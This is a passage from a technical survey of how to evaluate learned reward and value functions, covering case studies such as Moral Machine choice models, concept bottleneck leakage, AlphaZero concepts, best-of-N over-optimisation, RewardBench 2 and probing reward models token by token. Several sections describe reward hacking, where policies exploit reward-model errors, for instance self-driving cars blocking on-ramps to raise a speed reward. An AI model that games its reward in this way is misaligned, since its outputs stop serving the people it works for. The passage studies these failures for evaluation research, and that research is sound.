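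A model can have all the inputs it needs and still combine them too simply. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, found examples in data from the Moral Machine, a public experiment that collected about 40 million decisions on whom a driverless car should hit. They used about 15 million of these, in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

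Their choice model adds up a utility for each pedestrian in a group, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog. It applies one penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve, and another if the group is crossing illegally. It turns the difference between the two groups' values into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. They also trained a neural network on the same inputs. The choice model has 22 parameters and predicted 75.6% of held-out decisions correctly. The network has more than 3,000 parameters and reached 76.8%.

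A lookup table of how people decided each dilemma reached 80.4%. If the naive rule is a coin toss, the choice model is 84% complete and the network is 88% complete. Both completeness figures are slightly too low, because the researchers tested the table on the same decisions they used to build it.

The small difference between the two models showed that the choice model was missing something, but not what. The usual way to find out is to look at the cases where a model's predictions are furthest from the data. In the case with the largest gap, the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The choice model predicted that 11.5% of participants would choose to hit the people, but 99.4% of the 649 participants did. The 99.4% figure was probably a data error, because in 44 similar dilemmas between 11% and 26% of participants chose to hit the people.

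Agrawal and colleagues explain why this happens in large datasets. If y is the observed choice, f(x) the true tendency and g(x) the model's prediction, then

E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With enough different dilemmas, the largest gaps between model and data mostly reflect noise. They therefore compared the choice model with the neural network, whose predictions are less noisy because they draw on many similar dilemmas.

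The largest gaps then occurred in dilemmas with a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. In one of these, the choice model predicted that 70% of participants would hit the person. The network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. The choice model was wrong because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in utility between a person and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours people over animals, then repeated the process with other patterns in the gaps. After four rounds, the choice model was as accurate as the network, and a person could still read every term in it.

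New experiments largely confirmed three of these patterns. In one pattern, participants tended to excuse children who crossed illegally on their own, but were harsher if an adult was with them. In the experiment that tested this pattern, three of the four differences the researchers expected were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they expected no difference showed none.

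An evaluator can study a learned value function in the same way, by comparing its outputs with those of a simple published formula and looking for patterns in the largest gaps. In the Moral Machine study, the gaps could come only from combinations of inputs that the formula missed, since both models had the same inputs. If a function receives photographs or full texts, the gaps could also come from undeclared information. To separate the two causes, the evaluator can compare cases that share all their declared inputs. If the function gives those cases different values, a missed combination of declared inputs can't explain the difference.

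### Comparing cases that look identical on record

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) also uses matched cases, in a statistical test that needs only a record of features, expert judgements and outcomes. The null hypothesis is that judgements and outcomes are independent once the features are known, which would mean the expert adds nothing that an algorithm couldn't extract from the record.

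The evaluator pairs cases that have the same recorded features. If the null hypothesis is true, it shouldn't matter which of the two judgements goes with which case. The evaluator therefore swaps the judgements in each pair with probability one half, calculates the total error, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If almost none of the shuffled datasets has an error as low as the original's, the judgements contain useful information that the features lack.

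Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. They treated a physician's decision to hospitalise a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome: urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. The recorded features were the nine that make up the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. The table compares the physicians with simple rules for hospitalising everyone whose score is above a certain number.

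| Who is hospitalised | Share of all patients | Correct decisions | Share of adverse outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the physicians chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Scores above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Scores above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Scores above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The score is more accurate than the physicians, but the test found strong evidence that the physicians knew something the score doesn't include. Of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, 44 differed in both the physicians' decision and the outcome. In 42 of those 44, the physicians had hospitalised the patient who later had the adverse outcome. A physician can ask, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which none of the nine features records.

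The physicians can add information even though they are less accurate than the score. They are less accurate because they use the recorded features less well and accept many unnecessary admissions to avoid missing a serious case. The best predictor would probably combine the score with whatever the physicians noticed. It is unclear how much this would help, because a swap made no difference to the number of errors in 956 of the 1,000 pairs. The test shows that the extra information exists, but C or completeness would better indicate how much there is.

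To test a learned value function, the evaluator replaces the physicians' decisions with the function's values and the nine features with its declared inputs. It is important to check whether the share of shuffled datasets with a lower error than the original is unusually high, as well as whether it is unusually low. In the medical example, the marks for one correct answer and one wrong answer have a total squared error of 36 + 36 = 72, and swapping them reduces it to zero. Nearly every shuffled dataset would then have a lower error than the original, which is strong evidence that the reward model uses undeclared information in the wrong direction. If the information were only noise, about half of the shuffled datasets would have a lower error.

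The test becomes impractical when there are so many features that few cases match. Alur and colleagues also point out that the test ignores how the judgements may affect outcomes. A patient may avoid an adverse outcome because a physician hospitalised them, and the good decision then looks like an error in the record. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to actions and uses it to examine whether college advisers respond to facts about their students that are missing from administrative records.

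### Making the function use named concepts

A developer can try to keep undeclared information out of a model instead of measuring it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes concept bottleneck models, which score a case on a list of named concepts and then calculate the output from those scores alone. A house-price model of this kind might score photographs for "garden", "good repair" and "modern kitchen", and calculate a price from the three scores. Its training data must include labels for the concepts as well as prices.

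The accuracy lost depends on how much the concepts leave out. If the scores contain only what their names suggest, the model's error can't be lower than the lowest error achievable using those concepts alone. With the numbers used earlier, that minimum would be 5, even if adding one more concept would reduce it to 2. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that relying on the bottleneck alone can substantially reduce performance. Some developers therefore add a bypass, a second path from the full input to the output. This can recover the lost accuracy, but the named concepts no longer fully account for the output.

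Unnamed information can affect the model's prediction even without a bypass. Suppose one house has a garden overlooking a river, another has a garden overlooking a railway, and the model has no concept for either view. It might give "garden" a score of 0.99 for the first house and 0.90 for the second. Both scores correctly indicate a garden, but the part of the model that calculates the price can learn to add 200,000 for a score of 0.99 compared with 0.90. Researchers call this leakage. Anyone reading the scores would attribute the higher price to the garden, although it comes from the river view.

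Leakage depends partly on the training method. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes training the second stage on the true concept labels, on the first stage's predicted scores, or jointly with the first stage. The true labels are only yes or no, so a second stage trained on them cannot learn what small differences between scores mean. Rounding the scores to yes or no also reduces leakage, although according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* a weaker form remains.

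High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage, as the two gardens show. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training two simple classifiers to predict the final label, one from the true concept labels and the other from the model's concept scores. If the scores predict the label better, they must contain information that the true concept labels don't. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses information theory to measure leakage, both between the concepts and the final label and between one concept and another.

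A model can have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates leakage for four types of model, and one type scores only 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck, because it predicts the label from the image instead. An evaluator therefore has to check that the output depends on the concepts. This means seeing the concept scores, and ideally changing them, which requires internal access unless the developer offers an interface for it.

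### Teaching chess concepts that had no name

Concept bottlenecks are limited to concepts that people have already named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network includes a learned value function that evaluates positions and a policy that suggests moves. A search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations.

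For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates them at every step:

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

Here z⁺ is the network's activation in the preferred line and z⁻ is its activation in an inferior line. Of the vectors that meet these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few non-zero entries. Adding the vector for a known chess theme to the activations (a form of steering) made AlphaZero better at puzzles with that theme.

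To find the useful candidates, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and checked whether it then chose the final version's moves in new positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activations from AlphaZero's own games didn't consistently represent them better than activations from human games did.

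Four grandmasters, most of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or definitions for the concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and 24 of 52 afterwards.

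One successful concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often on both sides of the board. The grandmaster who studied it found none of AlphaZero's four moves beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another concept, about preferring space to material, was not taught successfully. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another puzzle on the same theme afterwards.

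The evidence is only suggestive. Only four players took part, the later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. Agreement is probably a good sign in chess, because AlphaZero plays better than any human, but there may be no comparable standard for a reward model or a house-price model.

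Even so, the results suggest that people can learn at least some of what a function's declared categories leave out. If people can learn to recognise a new concept reliably, an evaluator can have them label cases for that concept, add it to the declared inputs and repeat the completeness tests. Finding the concepts required access to AlphaZero's internals, but the lessons consisted of positions and AlphaZero's analysis of them, which someone could collect by running the program.

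### Noise and bias in undeclared information

Using unnamed information may only make a function noisier. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the effect of replacing each person with the linear formula that best describes that person's judgements. The formula uses only the recorded cues and gives them the same weights every time. Its average correlation with the outcomes was 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people themselves. On average, people lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from unrecorded information.

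The lens model equation shows when this happens. The formula's predictions correlate with the outcomes at G·Re, which in the earlier example is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The person also reached about 0.63, so a C of 0.3 is just enough to offset the noise, and with a smaller C the formula would do better than the person. An evaluator can make the same comparison for a learned function. If replacing its values with category averages doesn't increase the error on new cases, the undeclared information isn't helping on average.

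Bias is harder to detect because it can improve a function's score. In one of the follow-up experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals at a rate 11% to 28% lower than homeless men, old men and other adult men. In another, participants chose between a man and a woman, or between an athlete and a large person, at crossings without a signal. They treated men and large people in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but were more generous to women and athletes. A neural network can predict these choices accurately even if the choices are wrong.

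If the training data and the reference values share a prejudice that the declared inputs don't record, C will be positive and Alur and colleagues' test will indicate useful information. The physicians' test was more convincing because its outcomes were mostly medical events rather than other physicians' opinions.

The undeclared information may also be a proxy that fails on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a reward model scores short medical answers only by how confident they sound, and half of the answers are confident and half are correct. If tone matches quality (confident and correct, or cautious and wrong) in 80% of the training cases, C is 0.6. If it matches in only 20% of the answers from a newer language model, C is −0.6, although the reward model hasn't changed.

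## Testing the function by optimising against it

In the tests described so far, the evaluator chooses the cases. In use, people often choose cases by the function's own values. For example, a developer may keep the answer with the highest score, or train a language model to produce answers that score highly. This causes a distribution shift, because the highest-scoring cases tend to be ones the function overrates. An evaluator can test for this by deliberately finding or producing cases that the function scores highly, then checking their true value.

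### Why selection favours overrated cases

Suppose sixteen answers are equally good, and a reward model's scores differ from their true value only by random error. The highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error in its favour, so its score is too high even if the sixteen errors average zero.

When the answers differ in quality, a high score is partly a sign of quality and partly luck. Let the score be V = R + e, where R is the true value and e is an independent error, and let both have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among answers with score v, the average true value is

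E[R | V = v] = v × Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(e)),

which here is half of v. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner of a best-of-16 selection therefore has an expected score of 2.50 and an expected true value of 1.25.

| N | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overrating | True value of the best candidate |
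|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The function is the same in every row. It ranks 75% of random pairs correctly and its average error on random answers is zero, so an ordinary held-out test gives the same result whatever N the developer plans to use. A more accurate function overrates answers less. Halving the standard deviation of the error raises accuracy to 85% and lowers the overrating at N = 16 to 0.39.

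Selection still helps in this example because the winner's true value keeps rising with N, but rare, large errors can reverse that. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a fault in the reward model, so that it scores 10 but is worth −5. The winner's expected true value rises to about 1.27 at N = 50, then falls to −2.3 at N = 1,000, where 63% of selections include at least one such answer. On random pairs, the fault lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little for a test on 1,000 pairs to detect.

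Researchers call this kind of decline over-optimisation, a term associated with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The formula above for the average true value at a given score is from the same paper. To measure the decline without paying for large numbers of human judgements, Gao and colleagues used another reward model in place of the true reward. Later researchers used the same design to study which properties of a reward model predict how well it will serve as a target for optimisation.

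### Three tests and the access they need

Best-of-N is usually the test that takes the fewest resources. The evaluator generates N candidates for each prompt, scores them, and finds reference values for the winner and for one candidate drawn at random. This takes N queries per prompt but only two reference values. For a Bradley–Terry model, the evaluator can compare the winner's predicted advantage with its real one. In the example, the winner scores 2.50 above an average answer, which implies that raters will prefer it 92% of the time. The true difference is 1.25, which implies only 78%.

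Training a policy on the function takes more compute. The policy produces answers, the function scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Later answers may therefore be unlike any that existed when the test began. The evaluator must be able to query the function automatically and very often.

The test that usually takes the most compute is to freeze the function and train a new policy on it from scratch. This test matters when the function and a policy developed together, because the function may work only for the behaviour that policy showed.

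None of these tests requires the value function's weights. Training a policy against the function requires the policy's weights, but the evaluator can use an open model as the policy. The evaluator must also be able to query the function on full inputs. With a form that has only three fields, an evaluator can find the combination of entries that the function scores highest, but can't select among the houses or answers that have those same entries.

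With only recorded outputs, an evaluator can at most select among the listed cases. If the record contains 100 scored candidates for each prompt, the evaluator can draw subsets from it to simulate best-of-N for any N up to 100. The evaluator cannot train a policy against the function, because the record has no values for the new answers the policy would produce. A surrogate could supply those values, but the policy would then learn to exploit the surrogate's errors, and the result would be weak evidence about the original function.

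### Choosing robot movements from fixed lists

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, selected from fixed lists in this way to get better examples for training a robot-control model by imitation. For each of 384 test situations in a simulator, they had an existing movement and four alternatives generated by the control model. A video model predicted what each movement would look like, and a reward model scored the predicted videos. The researchers had also run every movement in the simulator, which gave a reference value for each.

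The highest-scored movement differed from the existing one in 310 situations. It was worse in 219 of these (71%). The average reference value still rose from 0.444 to 0.460, because the improvements were larger than the losses.

Overrating caused by selection is only part of the explanation. The alternatives were probably already poorer, since control models trained on randomly chosen movements did slightly worse than ones trained on the existing movements. The video model also made mistakes. A reward model trained and tested on recordings of the actual movements picked the best movement in 51% of situations, compared with 33% for predicted videos. Of the 310 replacements, 23 were seriously overrated, which the researchers defined as scoring at least 0.58 when the movement was worth at most 0.42, with a gap of at least 0.20.

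Kong and colleagues then trained an auditor, a separate model that uses the reward model's outputs and uncertainty, along with some properties of the video, to estimate the risk of serious overrating. Among the 310 replacements, serious overrating occurred in 23% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk and 2% of the fifth with the lowest. Their full method replaces an existing movement only if the predicted advantage is large enough and the estimated risk is low enough. It made 111 replacements, of which 59 were worse than the movements they replaced.

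The average reference value was again 0.460, so by that measure the auditor and the threshold brought no improvement. But averaged over three training runs, control models trained on movements chosen by the full method succeeded in 76.3% of attempts, compared with 74.2% for the highest score alone and 73.3% for the existing movements. In a smaller test with recordings of a real robot, the full method also chose more movements that finished the task without collisions or other faults, 42 out of 60 compared with 35. The test of selecting from a list therefore poorly predicted which rule would produce the better control model.

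### Where selection and training disagree

RewardBench 2 compares selection with training on a larger scale. Malik and colleagues built it from 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. They checked that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 widely used tests of language models, because a benchmark that shares questions with another test may predict that test's results for that reason alone. In every category except the one with several right answers, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

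To test whether the benchmark predicts best-of-N results, the researchers had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. They then calculated how well it would have scored with each of 113 reward models picking the answers. Across the reward models, these scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The choice of language model also helped, because the stronger ones the researchers tried got too many of the 16 answers right for it to matter much which was picked.

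They also used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the 17 results.

| Model the reward model was built from | Comparisons it learned from | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
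| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, including the one in the last row, but could not rank the decent ones. Nine reward models from the Tulu line, all trained on the kind of prompts used in PPO, had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

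The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 improved the policy by only 0.4 points. It was built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards. Two other reward models built from the same model also did badly. Trying a second setting for the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point didn't help. The two reward models trained only on the Skywork comparisons, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, did somewhat better but still fell short of the nine.

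Malik and colleagues attribute these results to the mismatch in lineage or prompts, but didn't test how the mismatch causes them. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's answers in the best-of-16 test, so they could evidently judge the policy's starting answers. They may have scored those answers too similarly for the policy to learn from, or overrated the answers that appeared later in training. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built from, which could have misdirected the policy's training. Five mismatched reward models and one policy are too few to tell which explanation is right. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

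### Accuracy as a predictor

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and policy quality more directly. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing a different share of the labels for each one. Each reward model then took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the achievable improvement a policy obtained:

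(true reward after training on the imperfect version − true reward at the start) / (true reward after training on the true reward − true reward at the start)

If the policy starts at 1, reaches 5 when trained on the true reward and reaches 3 when trained on the imperfect version, the result is 0.5.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, because reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Their best-of-N test used unusually many queries, about 3.5 million per reward model, because it had 1,280 candidates for each of 2,733 prompts.

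Calibration was a much worse predictor. Expected calibration error had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best-of-N outcome and 0.06 with the PPO outcome. Good calibration on a static test set is therefore little reason to expect a good policy, at least for reward models that differ in this way.

Accuracy was most informative for best-of-N when the test pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one, and for PPO when they combined a very good answer with a middling one. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards the top of the range. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly.

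Wen and colleagues also tracked the true reward as best-of-N selection became stronger. When they used one reward model as the true reward, selecting with any of the imperfect versions hardly lowered it. When they used another, almost all of the imperfect versions lowered it noticeably, although the accuracies were similar. As the earlier example shows, independent normal errors would not cause such a fall, so some of these imperfect versions must have had a more harmful kind of error that accuracy didn't measure. This qualifies the early work on over-optimisation, because an evaluator can't tell from accuracy whether the true reward will fall and has to optimise to find out.

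All ten reward models were closely related, and the true reward was itself a reward model. In a check with public reward models and GPT-4o as the judge, higher accuracy again tended to go with better best-of-32 results, though with a good deal of variation.

### The spread of the scores

Best-of-N depends only on how a reward model ranks the candidates. Policy training also depends on how far apart the scores are, so it is slow when the answers the policy is likely to write all score about the same.

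Razin and colleagues tested their proof of this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept its ranking of answers but reduced the differences between their scores. The table shows four of the rewards, rescaled to make their variances comparable.

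| Reward | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. The policy's improvement after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was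 designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so they do not establish a general rule that accuracy slows improvement.

Accuracy mattered more later in training. When training on a learned reward model continued for long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to cause this. On a test set of other models' answers, the reward model in the second row of the table would have scored higher than the one in the first. However, Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from taking the test answers from the policy, so how much this matters probably depends on how far the policy's answers differ from those of other models.

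Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the language model. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can't capture this. The evaluator can easily check the variance before training by scoring several of the policy's answers to each prompt, without any reference values. Low variance suggests that training will be slow, but scores can vary widely and still be wrong.

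### Training a fresh policy

In some forms of reward learning, a policy and a reward function are trained together. People compare samples of the policy's behaviour, the reward function learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Developers usually judge the result by how well this policy performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) asked whether the finished reward function could also train a new policy.

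One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They simulated the human comparisons from a known reward, so they could measure true performance. After the original policy had finished training, they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it with the same algorithm, starting from random parameters. They kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps.

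With more training, the original policy improved but the new policy got worse, so an evaluator who looked only at the original policy would have preferred the reward functions that were worst for training a new one.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained policy supplies mostly examples of good running. The reward function then learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but it is trained on few comparisons that involve stumbling or standing still, which is how a new policy starts. The comparisons they inspected fit this explanation, because those from the 8-million-step setting were concentrated at high rewards, while those from the 1-million-step setting covered the range more evenly. The researchers did not test the explanation by adding the missing comparisons.

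A second task shows another cause. An agent moves around a grid with two rooms and earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy mostly stayed there, so the reward function had little data about the outer room and sometimes gave high values to places in it by accident. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with one reward model as with five, so the difference could not be seen from their performance.

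In a simpler grid with a single goal, however, extra training didn't harm new policies, even though it moved the learned reward further from the true one, as measured by EPIC distance. McKinney and colleagues warn that their tasks and true rewards are simple, and that remedies that work at this scale may not work at a larger one.

Evaluators can also use optimisation to find errors and correct them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function that a person wrote. Such functions often reward something unintended. For instance, a reward for the average speed of traffic can lead self-driving cars to block the on-ramps to a highway. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a safer reference policy. It then learns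 a correction g, which it adds to the original reward:

corrected reward = original reward + g

When the original reward ranks two behaviours wrongly, a correction could raise the value of the better one or lower the value of the worse one. The method favours lowering the worse one, because most known failures come from rewards that are too high somewhere. It also tries to leave the reward unchanged for pairs that it already ranks correctly. The paper reports that this works as well as or better than the alternatives tested on tasks known for such failures, and needs far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

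The comparisons in this method come mainly from behaviour that the current reward encourages, where overrating does the most harm, but they cover only what the policies did in those rounds. To test whether the correction also works on other behaviour, one could freeze the corrected reward and train a fresh policy on it, preferably with a different algorithm and for longer.

### Interpreting the results

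Wen and colleagues point out that you can't tell from a trained policy's poor performance alone whether the fault lies in the reward function or in the optimisation. The training may have been too short, or its settings may have suited one reward model better than another.

Recording the function's own scores along with the reference values helps to distinguish a faulty function from a failed optimiser. If the scores rise while the reference values fall, the optimiser worked and the function overrates what it found. If neither rises much, the optimiser may have failed, or the scores may be too close together. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, one public reward model produced the largest increase in its own scores for every policy but not the best true reward, which suggests that the reward model was at fault. Training a second policy with the same settings on a reward known to work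 would help to rule out a faulty optimiser.

The test can also understate overrating if the reference values share errors with the model under test. Suppose the judge in the best-of-16 example is another reward model that shares half of the tested model's error variance. The winner scores 2.50 and has a true value of 1.25, but the judge scores it 1.87 on average. The measured overrating is then 0.62, half of the real amount. Shared errors average out over random cases, but optimisation selects the answers that both models overrate. People can share errors with a reward model too, for instance if both overrate answers with a confident tone.

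A good result applies only to the cases the optimiser reached. In the earlier example with a rare fault, an evaluator who runs best-of-16 on 100 prompts has a one in five chance of drawing no faulty answer. A developer who then selects from 1,000 candidates will get a faulty answer for about 63 prompts in 100. The same problem arises with policies, since longer training, a weaker penalty for leaving the starting point or a more capable agent can each produce answers that the test did not reach. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier work on deliberately flawed rewards in which more capable agents sometimes scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. A policy can also behave well even though the reward is wrong.

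The test should therefore optimise against the function at least as much as the developer intends to. An evaluator who increases the optimisation in steps, and obtains new reference values at each step, can also report where the true value stopped rising.

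## How much can be established by queries alone

Most of the tests described so far only require running the function on full inputs. Queries work especially well when the evaluator can set up situations exactly, or when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. In a larger input space, the evaluator can try only a sample and may miss the inputs on which the function fails.

### States the agent could not have reached

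An evaluator without the training data often can't tell whether a test case is new. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by testing an agent in states that its training could not have included. They call a state on-policy if the agent reaches it by following its own policy from the usual start. An off-policy state is one the agent could have reached by acting differently, so it may have visited that state while exploring. An unreachable state is valid under the environment's rules, but no sequence of actions leads there from the start. A value function that had memorised a value for every state the agent visited could do well on the first two kinds but would have no memorised value for the third.

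For each state s, they measure the value estimate error,

v̂(s) − v_π(s),

where v̂(s) is the critic's prediction and v_π(s) is the return the agent actually gets from there. If the critic predicts 50 and the agent goes on to collect 10, the error is 40. The evaluator finds the reference value by letting the agent play on.

Witty and colleagues' agents played Amidar, a video game in which the player earns points by walking along line segments for the first time while avoiding five enemies. The researchers wrote a version of the game that let them edit its state. They removed enemies, moved one enemy along its track, added a segment, marked up to four segments as already walked, or started the player somewhere else. In one example, marking a single segment as walked cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the level slightly closer to completion.

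The critic overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states in every experiment. From the usual start, its errors were small and roughly symmetrical around zero, so a test there would have found little wrong. The agent did worst when it started in a new place or with some segments already walked, and it often stood still until the game ended. These changes did not make the game much harder, since agents trained under them from the beginning earned 90% and 77% of the normal reward.

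The evidence comes from one game and one type of agent, but the method needs little access. The evaluator must be able to run the agent and control the simulator, but doesn't need the training episodes or the weights. Measuring the critic's error also requires the critic's predictions, which an interface that returns only the agent's actions wouldn't provide.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided sampling by making the input space small enough to test in full. Each of ten public reward models scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for the models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

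Two reward models from the same developer ranked words quite differently. The Gemma-based one put "LOVE" first, while the Llama-based one preferred "freedom". Near the bottom, the Gemma-based model had mostly slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model had mostly fragments of computer code, with the word "homosexuals" among them, almost at the very bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that terms for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data, so the models learned to give the terms themselves lower scores. Many of the reward models also scored more common words higher, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were.

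Because the question has no correct answer, the researchers used rankings from a website where about 12,500 people had compared pairs of things, people and concepts. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1). Out of more than 7,000 items, the human raters ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The human raters ranked "Black people" about 200th, and the models ranked it about 6,600th. The raters were volunteers who also saw pictures, which could explain moderate disagreement but is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

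The same exhaustive search isn't feasible for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token answers and 17 million billion three-token ones. Christian and colleagues therefore searched for high-scoring answers with a method that needs internal access because it uses gradients to choose which token to replace. For the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.6 on its own and 9.0 with asterisks around it, which mark bold type. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 4.4 means that raters should prefer the version with asterisks about 99% of the time. Nothing in the complete list of one-token scores indicated this. The gradient search isn't guaranteed to find the highest or lowest score.

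### Tracing a difference to the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could have been due to the wording of one question. To check, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the search with 54 versions of the question, half of them asking for the worst thing instead of the best. They compared words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", with words they associate with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

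Queries to the reward models established this difference but not its cause. To find the cause, the researchers looked at the language models that the reward models were built from, and found the same pattern in the probabilities that those models assign to the words. They also compared the language models directly, using a score for each possible answer:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

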